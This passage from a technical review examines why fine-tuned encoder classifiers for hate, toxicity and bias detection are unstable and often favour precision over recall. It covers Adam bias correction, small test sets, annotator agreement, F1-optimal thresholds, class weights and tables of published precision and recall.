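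Zhang and colleagues found a fault in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. (A gradient gives the direction in which a parameter should move to lower the loss.) The Adam optimiser divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero, and the average of the squares takes longer to reach a realistic value, so early updates are too large. Standard Adam corrects for this, but BERT's developers left the correction out. Without it, the update at step t is too large by a factor of

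(1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t)

Without bias correction, Adam's updates at its default decay rates are 6.5 times as large at step 10, 3.2 times at step 100 and 1.3 times at step 1,000. On RTE, 48% of Zhang and colleagues' uncorrected runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the variation between random seeds.

The same formula helps explain why training for more steps worked for Mosbach and colleagues, who also trained without the correction. They raised the learning rate from zero to its full value over the first 10% of steps. Three passes over 1,000 examples take about 188 steps, so the learning rate peaked around step 19, when updates were 6.3 times too large. Three passes over one of their full datasets, which has 8,600 examples, take about 1,600 steps, so the learning rate peaked around step 160, when updates were 2.6 times too large.

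Zhang and colleagues also found that BERT's top layers are a poor starting point for new tasks. With 1,000 MNLI examples, resetting some of those layers to random values raised accuracy from 52.2% to 66.4%. Training longer without the reset raised it to 67.5%, and doing both raised it to 68.8%, so the gains from the two methods largely overlap.

These remedies didn't end the problem. In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, Bui and Wang (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on six tasks following the 2020 guidelines, and accuracy still had an average standard deviation of 11.1 points over ten seeds. They attribute the variation to gradients cancelling out. If most examples in a batch belong to one class and the model already gets them right, their gradients can cancel those of the few examples it gets wrong. Their method shrinks the gradients of correctly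 classified examples early in training and gradually restores them. It raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8% and cut the standard deviation to 1.4 points.

In one failed run, the gradients of right and wrong examples pointed in opposing directions in 90% of steps. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a collapsed model gives every text nearly the same CLS vector, which would make the two classes' gradients oppose each other whatever caused the collapse. The improvement from shrinking the gradients is stronger evidence, but the learning rate could also matter. Du and Nguyen used corrected Adam and five passes through the data, and their BERT-large scores on RTE had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. When they raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 for BERT and 0.00003 for RoBERTa, 9 to 13 of every 20 runs failed.

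Most of this evidence comes from large models. Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in BERT-base, the size many flagging studies use. Among base-sized encoders, *Avey-B* (2026) found RoBERTa the steadiest over ten seeds and ModernBERT unstable on several tasks. In *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a study of toxic game chat, DeBERTaV3's training broke down within the first few steps because values in the attention layers exceeded the largest number the 16-bit format can hold. Converting the weights to 32 bits fixed the problem.

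Failed runs also complicate comparisons between encoders. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compared BERT with its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa by training both on many different samples of reviews. With 3,000 training reviews, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on most samples but had a lower average score because some of its runs failed.

### BERT ahead of DeBERTaV3 on 42 claims

On a very small dataset, the usual ranking of the encoders can reverse. In *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification*, Bukar, Abduljalil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base versions of three encoders to classify Nigerian health claims as true, false or misleading. They had 42 claims for training, 11 for validation and 14 for testing.

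| Model | Correct out of 14 | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa | 7 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTaV3 with class weighting and extra paraphrased claims | 5 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Bukar and colleagues report that DeBERTaV3 collapsed to the majority class. The last row fits this, since a model that gives all 14 claims the same label and gets five right has a weighted F1 of 0.19. RoBERTa's row also fits a collapse, onto a class with seven claims. If RoBERTa did collapse that way, DeBERTaV3 chose a class that was less common in the test set, probably one that the paraphrases had made more common in training.

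Training lasted only 60 steps (ten passes over 42 claims in batches of eight), about a third of the number at which Mosbach and colleagues already saw many failures. DeBERTaV3 also had half the learning rate of the other two models. In any case, the test can't establish how the encoders rank. Even if BERT got every claim right that the plain DeBERTaV3 did, plus four more, two equally good models would differ that much by chance one time in eight.

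DeBERTa trains well with more data, and it leads most of the hate speech comparisons, which use much larger training sets. A DeBERTa run in *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), trained on the small RTE dataset, classified 77.6% of the validation examples correctly. The best of Dodge and colleagues' 625 BERT-large runs got 77.3%, which is one example fewer. DeBERTa's advantage therefore seems to require more than 42 training examples, but these studies don't show how many a flagging task would need.

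### Shortcuts

The same DeBERTa run labelled every training example correctly. Its average penalty on the validation examples was 1.00, worse than the 0.69 from scoring every example 0.5, because it made some mistakes with very high confidence. Once a model fits all its training texts, its results on those texts can't reveal that it has learned the wrong rule.

Many wrong rules can fit a small dataset. Suppose 8 of 100 hateful training posts contain the word "deport" and none of 200 harmless posts do. Flagging posts that contain the word lowers the training loss, but the classifier may then flag news reports about deportation. A larger dataset would probably include some harmless uses of the word.

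More labels don't help if the labels themselves contain the shortcut. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected German TikTok comments and separated hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. When they asked GPT-5.2 for a single judgement, it labelled 62% of the comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile. When they asked separately whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, the share fell to 34%, almost the same as in the human labels. For comments about border control, however, GPT-5.2's share was still 49 percentage points higher than the human share. An encoder trained on those labels could learn to treat the topic itself as a sign of hostility.

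### What more labels add

Hakimi and colleagues also trained four encoders on random samples of 530 human-labelled comments and on all 3,800, with ten seeds each.

| Encoder | Macro F1, 530 labels | Macro F1, 3,800 labels | F1 for hostile comments, 530 labels | F1 for hostile comments, 3,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.695 | 0.740 | 0.527 | 0.603 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.677 | 0.726 | 0.492 | 0.573 |
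| gbert-base | 0.690 | 0.735 | 0.529 | 0.599 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.548 | 0.594 |

Using seven times as many labels raised macro F1 by 2 to 5 points and F1 for the hostile class by 5 to 8 points, and the extra labels cost about $270. When GPT-5.2 supplied the labels, increasing the training set from 3,800 to 24,774 comments changed macro F1 by between −1.8 and +2.8 points. Choosing comments for which the classifier's predictions were least certain gave no reliable advantage over choosing them at random.

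The gains from adding labelled texts don't always shrink steadily. *MUTEX* (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa to mark toxic passages in Urdu. The largest gain, 3.3 points of F1, came when the training set grew from 5,737 to 8,605 texts. The last 2,868 of the 14,342 texts added only 0.7 points.

Some labelled texts add little to training. In *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation*, Desai, Kewalramani and Mandal (2025) report competitive results with 75% of their training examples. However, they also added slang to BERT's vocabulary, which could have made up for some of the missing data.

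Reports of success with few labels sometimes leave the validation set out of the label count. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that a large labelled validation set makes such results look better than they should. For example, a team that trains on 200 texts and uses another 2,000 to choose its model needs 2,200 labelled texts.

### What a test on 24 texts can show

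Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six chatbots for messages justifying digital abuse, often of a partner. They fine-tuned BERT-base to sort the answers into refusals, compliance, and compliance with a warning. They trained it on 192 answers, validated it on 24 and tested it on another 24, where it had a macro F1 of 0.91.

If the classifier got 22 of the 24 test answers right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.74 to 0.98. The interval for a single class is wider. The test set had seven answers that complied with a warning, and finding six of them gives a recall of 0.86 with an interval from 0.49 to 0.97.

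Lyu and colleagues report a much narrower interval for macro F1, 0.86 to 0.95. They redrew the test answers at random, with repeats, 1,000 times and recalculated the score each time. But with two errors among 24 answers, about 12% of the redrawn sets would contain neither error and score 1.00, so the upper end of the interval should be 1.00. They also report a recall of 0.93 for a class with nine answers, but the nearest possible values are 0.89 (8/9) and 1.00.

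Their main findings have better support than this test provides. A human coder checked about 1,440 other answers, prioritising those the classifier was unsure about, and agreed with it on 97.2%. Two coders also confirmed all 196 answers in which ChatGPT or Claude had complied.

The uncertainty in a measured recall depends more on the number of positives in the test set than on the total number of texts. For different numbers of positives, the table below shows the 95% interval around a measured recall of 0.80 and how many randomly chosen comments someone would have to label to find that many positives if 7.6% of comments were positive, as in Yue's news comments.

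| Positives in the test set | Comments to label | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 130 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 25 | about 330 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| 100 | about 1,300 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 400 | about 5,300 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

A small test may not even show whether a classifier is conservative. That depends only on its errors, because a conservative classifier is one with more misses than false alarms. Five misses and one false alarm may look like a clear pattern, but six coin tosses come out at least that one-sided 22% of the time. Hakimi and colleagues' test set of 1,020 comments was large enough to show a direction. Trained on 3,800 human labels, their encoders made 118 to 150 false alarms and 65 to 77 misses, so they were not conservative. (The training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which encourages flagging.)

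### When annotators disagree

A classifier can't be expected to match labels better than careful people do. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that agreement between crowdworkers on toxicity is typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Hakimi and colleagues' annotators reached 0.43 to 0.49, but only 0.18 in an early trial that asked for a single overall judgement.

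A majority vote removes some of the errors. If each annotator is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, two of them agree on a share of texts equal to

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement on 80% of texts then means that each annotator is right 89% of the time, and the majority of three is right 96% of the time. Majority voting helps less in practice because annotators tend to struggle with the same texts. An expert who relabelled 120 of Hakimi and colleagues' comments agreed with the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

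The encoders trained on 3,800 human labels matched the crowd's majority label on about 80% of the test comments, roughly 8 points below the expert. A classifier that scored well above 88% would be good at predicting this particular crowd, but it wouldn't necessarily recognise hostility better than the expert.

Developers can also train a classifier on the spread of the annotators' votes instead of the majority label. When *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) did this with DeBERTaV3, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.49 to 0.64. This makes the model more useful for deciding which texts a person should check.

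Label errors can make a classifier look conservative when it isn't. If annotators labelling 1,000 comments overlook 8 of the 80 harmful ones and wrongly mark 18 harmless ones as harmful, the labels contain 90 positives. A perfect classifier flags the 80 harmful comments, and 72 of those flags match the labels, so its measured precision is 0.90 and its measured recall is 0.80. If the annotators instead overlook 16 harmful comments and wrongly mark 5 harmless ones, the same classifier has a measured precision of 0.80 and a measured recall of 0.93.

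## Why precision often exceeds recall

Even when every label is right, a classifier can produce more false negatives than false positives. The default threshold of 0.5 is often enough to cause this, because harmful texts that are hard to recognise tend to score below 0.5 even if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities. Class weights, resampling or a lower threshold can raise recall above precision, but they also increase false positives.

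### Misses and false alarms

Dividing precision by recall cancels their shared numerator, the number of flagged positives, or hits:

precision / recall = positives / flags

The positives are the hits plus the misses, and the flags are the hits plus the false alarms. For any classifier with at least one hit, precision is therefore higher than recall exactly when misses outnumber false alarms. If a paper reports a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60, its classifier flagged two thirds as many texts as there were positives.

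When each text gets exactly one of several labels, the identity applies to each class separately, and a classifier that assigns "hateful" too rarely must assign some other label too often.

### Accurate scores can give too few flags

A text that a calibrated model scores at 0.4 adds 0.4 to the expected number of positives, so the expected total is the sum of all the scores. Suppose such a model scores 1,000 texts like this:

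| Score | Texts | Expected positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 800 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 131 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 100 texts, of which 75 are true positives and 25 are false positives. It misses another 56 positives. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.57 and F1 is 0.65. At 0.35, the model flags another 100 texts, which all score 0.4. This adds 40 true positives and 60 false positives. Precision falls to 0.575, recall rises to 0.88 and F1 rises to 0.69.

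When scores are calibrated, the default threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest total errors, in this example 81 compared with 101 at the lower threshold. The model is conservative at 0.5 because more positives fall below the threshold than negatives fall above it.

Rare positives alone don't guarantee that precision exceeds recall. If a calibrated model scores 100 texts at 0.6 and 900 at 0.01, and flags only the first 100, the expected number of positives is 69, of which 60 are flagged. Because the model flags more texts than there are positives, its recall of 0.87 is well above its precision of 0.60.

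*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) covers the same effect in software that guesses the race of US voters and assigns each voter to the most likely group. The paper includes a proof that this rule can miscount groups even when the scores are calibrated. The miscount is at most the model's average error, which is the average of 1 minus the score of the correct label. In the example above, the average error is 0.112, so the shortfall could be up to 112 texts per 1,000, but it is 31. The shortfall is zero when the model always gives the correct label a score of 1, and a calibrated model that gives every text the same scores assigns them all the most common label.

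They also found that in North Carolina, the software labelled 28.2% fewer voters as African-American than described themselves that way. Poor calibration accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this, and choosing the most likely group accounted for the other 11.9. That rule produced fewer voters of colour than the scores implied in every state except Hawaii and New Mexico. White voters are not the largest group in Hawaii, but they are in New Mexico, so the most common class doesn't always gain.

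### The best threshold for F1 is half the best F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when a classifier's scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5.

A short version of the argument starts from F1 written in counts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (flags + positives)

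Suppose a set of flags has the highest possible F1, called F. Flagging one more text with score s adds s expected hits and one flag, while the number of positives stays the same:

new F1 = (2 × hits + 2s) / (flags + positives + 1)

The numerator grows by 2s and the denominator by 1. This raises the fraction only if 2s is greater than F, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is above that average. Flagging a text therefore helps if s is above F/2 and hurts if s is below it. The same reasoning in reverse applies to removing a flag, so the best set consists of the texts that score above F/2. (The argument treats expected counts as actual counts, which is accurate for large collections.)

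In the worked example the best F1 is 0.69, which puts the threshold at about 0.35, so the texts scored 0.4 are flagged. In an easier collection with a best F1 of 0.90, the threshold would be 0.45 and the same texts would not be flagged.

The theorem doesn't imply that the number of flagged texts will match the number of positives. If a calibrated model scores 100 texts at 0.95 and 100 at 0.2, the best F1 is 0.88 and the threshold is 0.44. The model then flags 100 texts, but the expected number of positives is 115, so it is still conservative.

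Maximising F1 can also have absurd results. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a model gives every text the same calibrated score, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1. In Yue's news comments, where prevalence is 7.6%, such a model would score every comment 0.076, and flagging them all would give an F1 of 0.14. The threshold that maximises F1 is half that value, or 0.07, so every comment would be flagged.

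Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) proved in *Optimizing F-Measures* that flagging texts by the best threshold on their true probabilities gives the highest possible F1. Real scores only approximate those probabilities. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) show in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* that a threshold on the scores of an ordinarily trained model can fall short of the best F1. They propose training several classifiers with different penalties for misses and false alarms and keeping the one with the highest F1.

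### Rare positives, varied positives and the loss function

The threshold effect occurs only if some positives get low or middling scores, which is more likely when positives are rare. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves that, for a simple kind of two-class data, even the best possible classifier predicts the more common class too often if the features separate the classes only weakly.

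Rare positives can also harm training. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analysed linear classifiers with far more parameters than training examples. Such a model learns a direction for each class and scores an example by how far the example lies along that direction. Noise from the many examples of the common class dominates the rare class's direction, so the model does badly on new examples of the rare class. Their formulas match simulations closely, but their tests on real data used images.

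Experiments support both accounts. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, removed some of the cats or dogs from a set of training images, and the network assigned more test images to the class they had left intact. For text, Alve, Naznin and colleagues (2024), in *HierSentNet*, trained a linear classifier on 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% were hateful, 77% offensive and the rest neither. Its precision for hateful tweets was 0.55 and its recall was 0.27. Rarity is a proven cause in simple models, and its effect has been measured on images. The tweet result is consistent with rarity as a cause but doesn't separate it from other possible causes.

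A second possible cause is that harmful texts vary more than harmless ones. A training set may contain only a handful of threats, coded insults and stereotypes about each group. A text with a new kind of harm would then resemble few of the training positives and get a low score, even if positives were common overall. This is a conjecture, and the nearest theory is Mor and Carmon's, in which the error on a class depends on both its size and the strength of its signal. Positives that have less in common probably have a weaker shared signal. A direct test would vary the number of kinds of harm while keeping the number of positives fixed.

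The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is not a cause by itself. If a share p of similar texts are positives, their average penalty at score s is

−p ln(s) − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

This is lowest at s = p, so with enough data the loss favours accurate probabilities. Focal loss, a common alternative for rare classes, multiplies each text's penalty by (1 − score of the correct label)^γ, so texts whose correct label already scores high count for less. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that the resulting scores are not true probabilities and can be too high or too low.

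With focal loss at the common setting γ = 2, the score that minimizes expected loss is 0.42 for texts with a true probability of 0.3, and 0.58 for texts with a true probability of 0.7. Both scores stay on the same side of 0.5 as the true probabilities, so in theory focal loss doesn't change which texts are flagged at the default threshold. It matters more at lower thresholds. For example, a threshold of 0.35 would flag texts with a true probability as low as 0.16.

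### When scores crowd near 0 and 1

Lowering the threshold adds flags only if some texts score between the new threshold and the old one. A network trained for a long time may score few texts in that range. If only 10 of 1,000 texts score between 0.1 and 0.5, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 10 flags.

Byrd and Lipton explain how the gap arises. Once a network classifies every training text correctly, it can lower the penalty further by increasing the size of all its z values, the numbers that the sigmoid turns into scores. No finite size minimizes the penalty, so the values keep growing unless something limits them, such as an extra penalty on large weights.

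A text with z = −0.4 has a score of 0.40, so a threshold of 0.35 would flag it. If every z value is multiplied by ten, the text has z = −4 and a score of 0.018. The texts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but producing the same flags now requires a threshold of 0.002. A search from 0.1 to 0.9, the range Jeon and colleagues used, would miss it.

Developers can avoid this problem by choosing a threshold for z instead of the score. Logit adjustment, one of the methods Mor and Carmon analyse, does much the same by subtracting a constant for each class from the outputs after training. They show that it can largely correct the effects of imbalance in their model. Neither method can flag a positive that ranks below thousands of harmless texts without flagging those texts too.

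### What class weights do in theory

A class weight multiplies the penalty for positives by a number w. Texts with a true probability p then have the lowest average penalty at

score = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

This score reaches 0.5 when p = 1 / (1 + w), so training with weight w and a threshold of 0.5 should produce the same flags as unweighted training with a threshold of 1 / (1 + w).

Developers often set w to the number of negatives divided by the number of positives, which makes the equivalent threshold equal to the prevalence. In the worked example, w would be 6.6 and the equivalent threshold 0.13. Texts with a true probability of 0.4 would score 0.82. In *Aaron at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Anampiu (2026) used this formula to train RoBERTa-base to recognise kinds of polarising posts. The rarest kind, hostility over gender or sexuality, got a weight of 42. In theory, the model would then flag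 any post with more than a 2.3% probability of being that kind.

The theory fails when a network fits its training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers with weights from 1:256 to 256:1. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on how many images the network assigned to each class. They explain that the boundary between the classes comes to depend on where the training examples lie, not on their weights. Copying positives has the same weakness because the copies lie in the same places as the originals, whereas removing negatives changes the set of examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained mathematically why the effect of the weights fades. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reported the same fading on images.

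The effect of class weights fades slowly as encoders train. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT-base to recognise paraphrases, the more extreme weights affected the predictions for over 100 passes through the data. Fine-tuning usually stops after three or four passes, so class weights should still work in most flagging studies.

### Measured gains from class weights and resampling

Three studies compare encoders with and without class weights on polarising or toxic text. In *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal*, Oguntade (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual DeBERTaV3 to detect polarising posts, and *CoGate-LSTM* (2025) includes a test of BERT on toxic comments.

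| Encoder and task | Measure | No weights | Class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, kinds of polarising post (Anampiu) | macro F1 | 0.412 | 0.472 |
| Multilingual DeBERTaV3, polarising or not (Oguntade) | macro F1 | 0.721 | 0.803 |
| BERT, toxic comments (*CoGate-LSTM*) | F1 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

All of these are validation scores, and the first two come from a single seed. Anampiu's gain may also include the effect of threshold tuning, because the paper reports the same 5.98 points as the largest gain from tuning. Oguntade writes that the unweighted models collapsed to the majority class, but with 36% positives, a full collapse would give a macro F1 of 0.39, so the model that scored 0.721 must have flagged many posts correctly.

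None of the three gives precision and recall for the comparison, so the gains don't show how many false alarms the weights added. Weighting can add many, as with the reweighted RoBERTa-large in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark.

Weighting the loss doesn't always raise recall. In *Addressing Data Imbalance in Transformer-Based Multi-Label Emotion Detection with Weighted Loss* (2025), weights generally raised the precision of BERT and RoBERTa, especially for rare emotions, while recall fluctuated and sometimes fell. RoBERTa gained little overall. The best weight also varies. *Cost-Sensitive BERT for Generalisable Sentence Classification with Imbalanced Data* (2020) tried weights well above the class ratio and settled on 4 for propaganda sentences.

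Alve and colleagues' comparison of remedies is the most complete, although it uses a linear classifier instead of an encoder. They averaged the results for hateful tweets over five random splits. (The precision values in the last three rows are approximate, calculated from F1 and recall.)

| Remedy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Offensive tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 1.5% |
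| Class weights | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 5.0% |
| Copying tweets from the rarer classes | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 5.8% |
| Removing tweets from the larger classes | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 14.8% |
| Shifting the scores after training | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 5.5% |

Every remedy moved recall above precision. Class weights, copying and shifting had almost the same F1, so shifting the scores of a finished model, which takes the least compute, did about as well as retraining. Removing tweets caught the most hate but mislabelled one offensive tweet in seven, which Alve and colleagues attribute to the loss of most of the training data. On a second dataset, where hateful posts were not rare, class weights lowered F1 for hate from 0.757 to 0.737.

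Class weights also damaged calibration. The average gap between scores and frequencies rose from 0.019 to 0.054 on the tweets and from 0.058 to 0.150 on the second dataset. Dividing all z values by a constant chosen on validation data reduced the gaps to 0.019 and 0.030. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports similar damage in medicine, where correcting the imbalance in the training data made logistic regression models greatly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome and did not improve their AUROC.

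### What a lower threshold costs

In *Meta Learning with Language Models*, Vassilev, Jin and Hasan (2023) combined the scores of five language models, including BERT and a related model pretrained on tweets. They applied this combination to Reddit posts, about 80% of which were neutral. For each kind of abuse, they chose the threshold that maximised F1 on validation data. Each cell shows the test result at the default threshold, then at the chosen one.

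| Target of the abuse | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identity, such as a religion | 0.678 / 0.504 | 0.338 / 0.478 | 0.451 / 0.488 |
| An affiliation, such as a political party | 0.573 / 0.418 | 0.343 / 0.476 | 0.429 / 0.443 |
| A person | 0.609 / 0.471 | 0.302 / 0.427 | 0.403 / 0.441 |

At the default threshold, precision was 1.7 to 2 times as high as recall. Switching to the thresholds with the highest F1 on the validation data raised F1 by only 1 to 4 points but changed the errors a great deal. For identity attacks, which made up 513 posts, the new thresholds added roughly 70 correct flags and 160 false alarms. Accuracy over all classes fell from 0.821 to 0.780. The combined model had under-flagged all three kinds of abuse. With the new thresholds, it slightly over-flagged abuse of affiliations but still under-flagged the other two kinds.

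## Published precision and recall for harmful and biased text

In published results for encoder classifiers, precision exceeds recall somewhat more often than the reverse, but not often enough to be a rule. Excluding classifiers that developers tuned for precision, 16 of the results below have higher precision, nine have higher recall, and one is a tie. All six results for biased wording have higher precision. For hate, toxicity and offensive language, precision is higher in eight results and recall is higher in nine.

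### Which results count

Only precision and recall for the problematic class show whether a classifier is conservative, because averaging over both classes can reverse which of the two is higher. On news sentences from BABE, Chen and colleagues' BERT-base has a precision of 0.880 and a recall of 0.789 for biased sentences, and 0.766 and 0.865 for unbiased ones. Averaged over the two classes, precision is 0.823 and recall is 0.827, so a conservative classifier appears to flag slightly too many sentences. The count excludes Ghosh and colleagues' RoBERTa because they report only macro F1, which doesn't show whether precision or recall is higher.

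When it's unclear whether figures are averages, accuracy provides a check. For each positive in the test set, a classifier makes on average (1 − recall) misses and (recall/precision − recall) false alarms. Errors make up 1 − accuracy of all decisions, so

share of positives = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall)

*Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models, gives BERT an accuracy of 0.914, a precision of 0.927 and a recall of 0.924 on a merged hate speech dataset. If the precision and recall describe a single class, these figures imply that the class makes up 58% of the test texts. The figures for DistilBERT and ALBERT, two compact relatives of BERT, and for the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa imply the same share. Four models tested on the same texts should agree like this if their figures describe one class, but probably wouldn't if the figures were averages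 across classes. That class is presumably the hateful one, as is usual.

### The count

Raza, Rahman and Zhang (*BEADS*, 2024) used GPT-4 to label 50,000 texts from news and social media for bias and toxicity, and a panel of 12 experts reviewed the labels. Mazzoni and Failla (*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, 2026) ran five ready-made Detoxify toxicity classifiers on two collections of social media posts, OLID and HateXplain. La Rocca, Corso and Pierri (*Evaluating AI capabilities in detecting conspiracy theories on YouTube*, 2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise videos about conspiracy theories.

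Two more results come from *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a DistilBERT filter for harmful prompts, and *A Hybrid DeBERTa and Gated Broad Learning System for Cyberbullying Detection* (2025), which adds a second kind of network to DeBERTa. The last four rows of the table list classifiers whose developers deliberately favoured precision. They come from *Optimus* (2025), a method for keeping chatbots from becoming toxic during fine-tuning, and *Towards Detecting Cascades of Biased Medical Claims on Twitter* (Tiderman, Sanchez Mercedes and colleagues, 2023).

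Several of the shares of positives are calculated from the published scores. "Default" means 0.5, which is an assumption except for BEADs and Detoxify.

| Dataset | Positives | Encoder | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABE, biased news sentences | 56% | BERT-base | default | 0.880 | 0.789 |
| BABE | 56% | BERT-large | default | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| BABE | 56% | RoBERTa-base | default | 0.901 | 0.803 |
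| BEADs, bias | 50% | DistilBERT | default | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| BEADs, bias | 50% | BERT-large | default | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| BEADs, bias | 50% | RoBERTa-large | default | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| BEADs, toxicity | 50% | DistilBERT | default | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| BEADs, toxicity | 50% | BERT-large | default | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BEADs, toxicity | 50% | RoBERTa-large | default | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Merged hate speech data | 58% | BERT | default | 0.927 | 0.924 |
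| Merged hate speech data | 58% | DistilBERT | default | 0.927 | 0.923 |
| Merged hate speech data | 58% | ALBERT | default | 0.936 | 0.904 |
| Merged hate speech data | 58% | XLM-RoBERTa | default | 0.908 | 0.931 |
| OLID, offensive tweets | 33% | five Detoxify encoders | default, any category | 0.76–0.84 | 0.49–0.56 |
| HateXplain, offensive posts | 42% | five Detoxify encoders | default, any category | 0.50–0.52 | 0.59–0.66 |
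| YouTube conspiracy videos | 36% | RoBERTa | default | 0.695 | 0.633 |
| Harmful prompts | 91% | DistilBERT | any category above its threshold | 0.986 | 0.771 |
| Mendeley-II, cyberbullying | 50% | DeBERTa hybrid | default | 0.937 | 0.957 |
| Offensive chatbot text | – | BERT | tuned for precision | 0.897 | 0.599 |
| Specialized toxic chatbot text | – | BERT | tuned for precision | 0.865 | 0.600 |
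| Medical claims in tweets | 11% | RoBERTa | 0.91, for precision | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Medical claims in tweets | 11% | BERT | tuned for precision | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Excluding the last four rows, the table has 26 results, counting each Detoxify encoder separately. Precision is at least 5 points higher than recall in 12 of them, and recall is at least 5 points higher than precision in six. In the remaining eight, the two differ by less than 5 points.

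These results aren't independent, since ten come from the same five classifiers and most of the others share a dataset. If we count each of the nine tasks once and call it conservative when most of its models are, six are conservative and three are not. If each task were equally likely to be conservative or not, at least six of the nine would be conservative about 25% of the time.

Small gaps between precision and recall can also reverse easily. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* reports that cleaning up the text before training raised XLM-RoBERTa's precision from 0.908 to 0.926 and lowered its recall from 0.931 to 0.881. BERT's gap grew from less than half a percentage point to 5 points.

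### BABE, where biased sentences aren't rare

Precision is 7 to 10 points higher than recall for the three encoders in the table, even though Chen and colleagues describe their sentences as half biased and half unbiased. This suggests that the rarity of positives is not the only reason classifiers are conservative.

The published scores don't quite fit a balanced test set. BERT-base wrongly flagged 13.5% of the unbiased sentences and missed 21.1% of the biased ones. Those rates give a precision of 0.880 only if about 56% of the test sentences are biased. In a test set of about 414 sentences, BERT-base would have missed roughly 49 biased sentences and wrongly flagged roughly 25 unbiased ones.

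This discrepancy has little effect on the conclusion. With the same error rates on a balanced test, BERT-base would have a precision of 0.854, still well above its recall of 0.789, and RoBERTa-base would have a precision of about 0.88, compared with a recall of 0.803. If 56% is right, biased sentences are the more common class, which makes rarity an even worse explanation.

A better explanation is the effect of the default threshold on biased sentences that are hard to recognise. The scores fit this explanation but don't test it, and disagreement among the annotators could produce a similar pattern.

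### Training on the words that experts highlighted

BABE's annotators also highlighted the words that made a sentence biased, an average of 1.72 tokens per biased sentence. Chen and colleagues used these highlights as a second training signal. They added a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

loss = classification loss + 0.5 × attention loss

The attention loss is the average squared difference between two lists of numbers. The first contains the CLS token's last-layer attention to each token, rescaled to the range 0 to 1. The second has a 1 for each token that the experts highlighted and a 0 for every other token. The loss therefore penalizes attention to words that the experts did not highlight. Chen and colleagues chose its weight of 0.5 by testing eight values on BERT-base. At a weight of 5, macro F1 on validation data was more than 5 points lower than without the attention loss.

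| Encoder | Precision, standard | Recall, standard | Precision, with highlights | Recall, with highlights | Flags per 100 biased sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.880 | 0.789 | 0.907 | 0.732 | 90 → 81 |
| BERT-large | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.877 | 0.800 | 92 → 91 |
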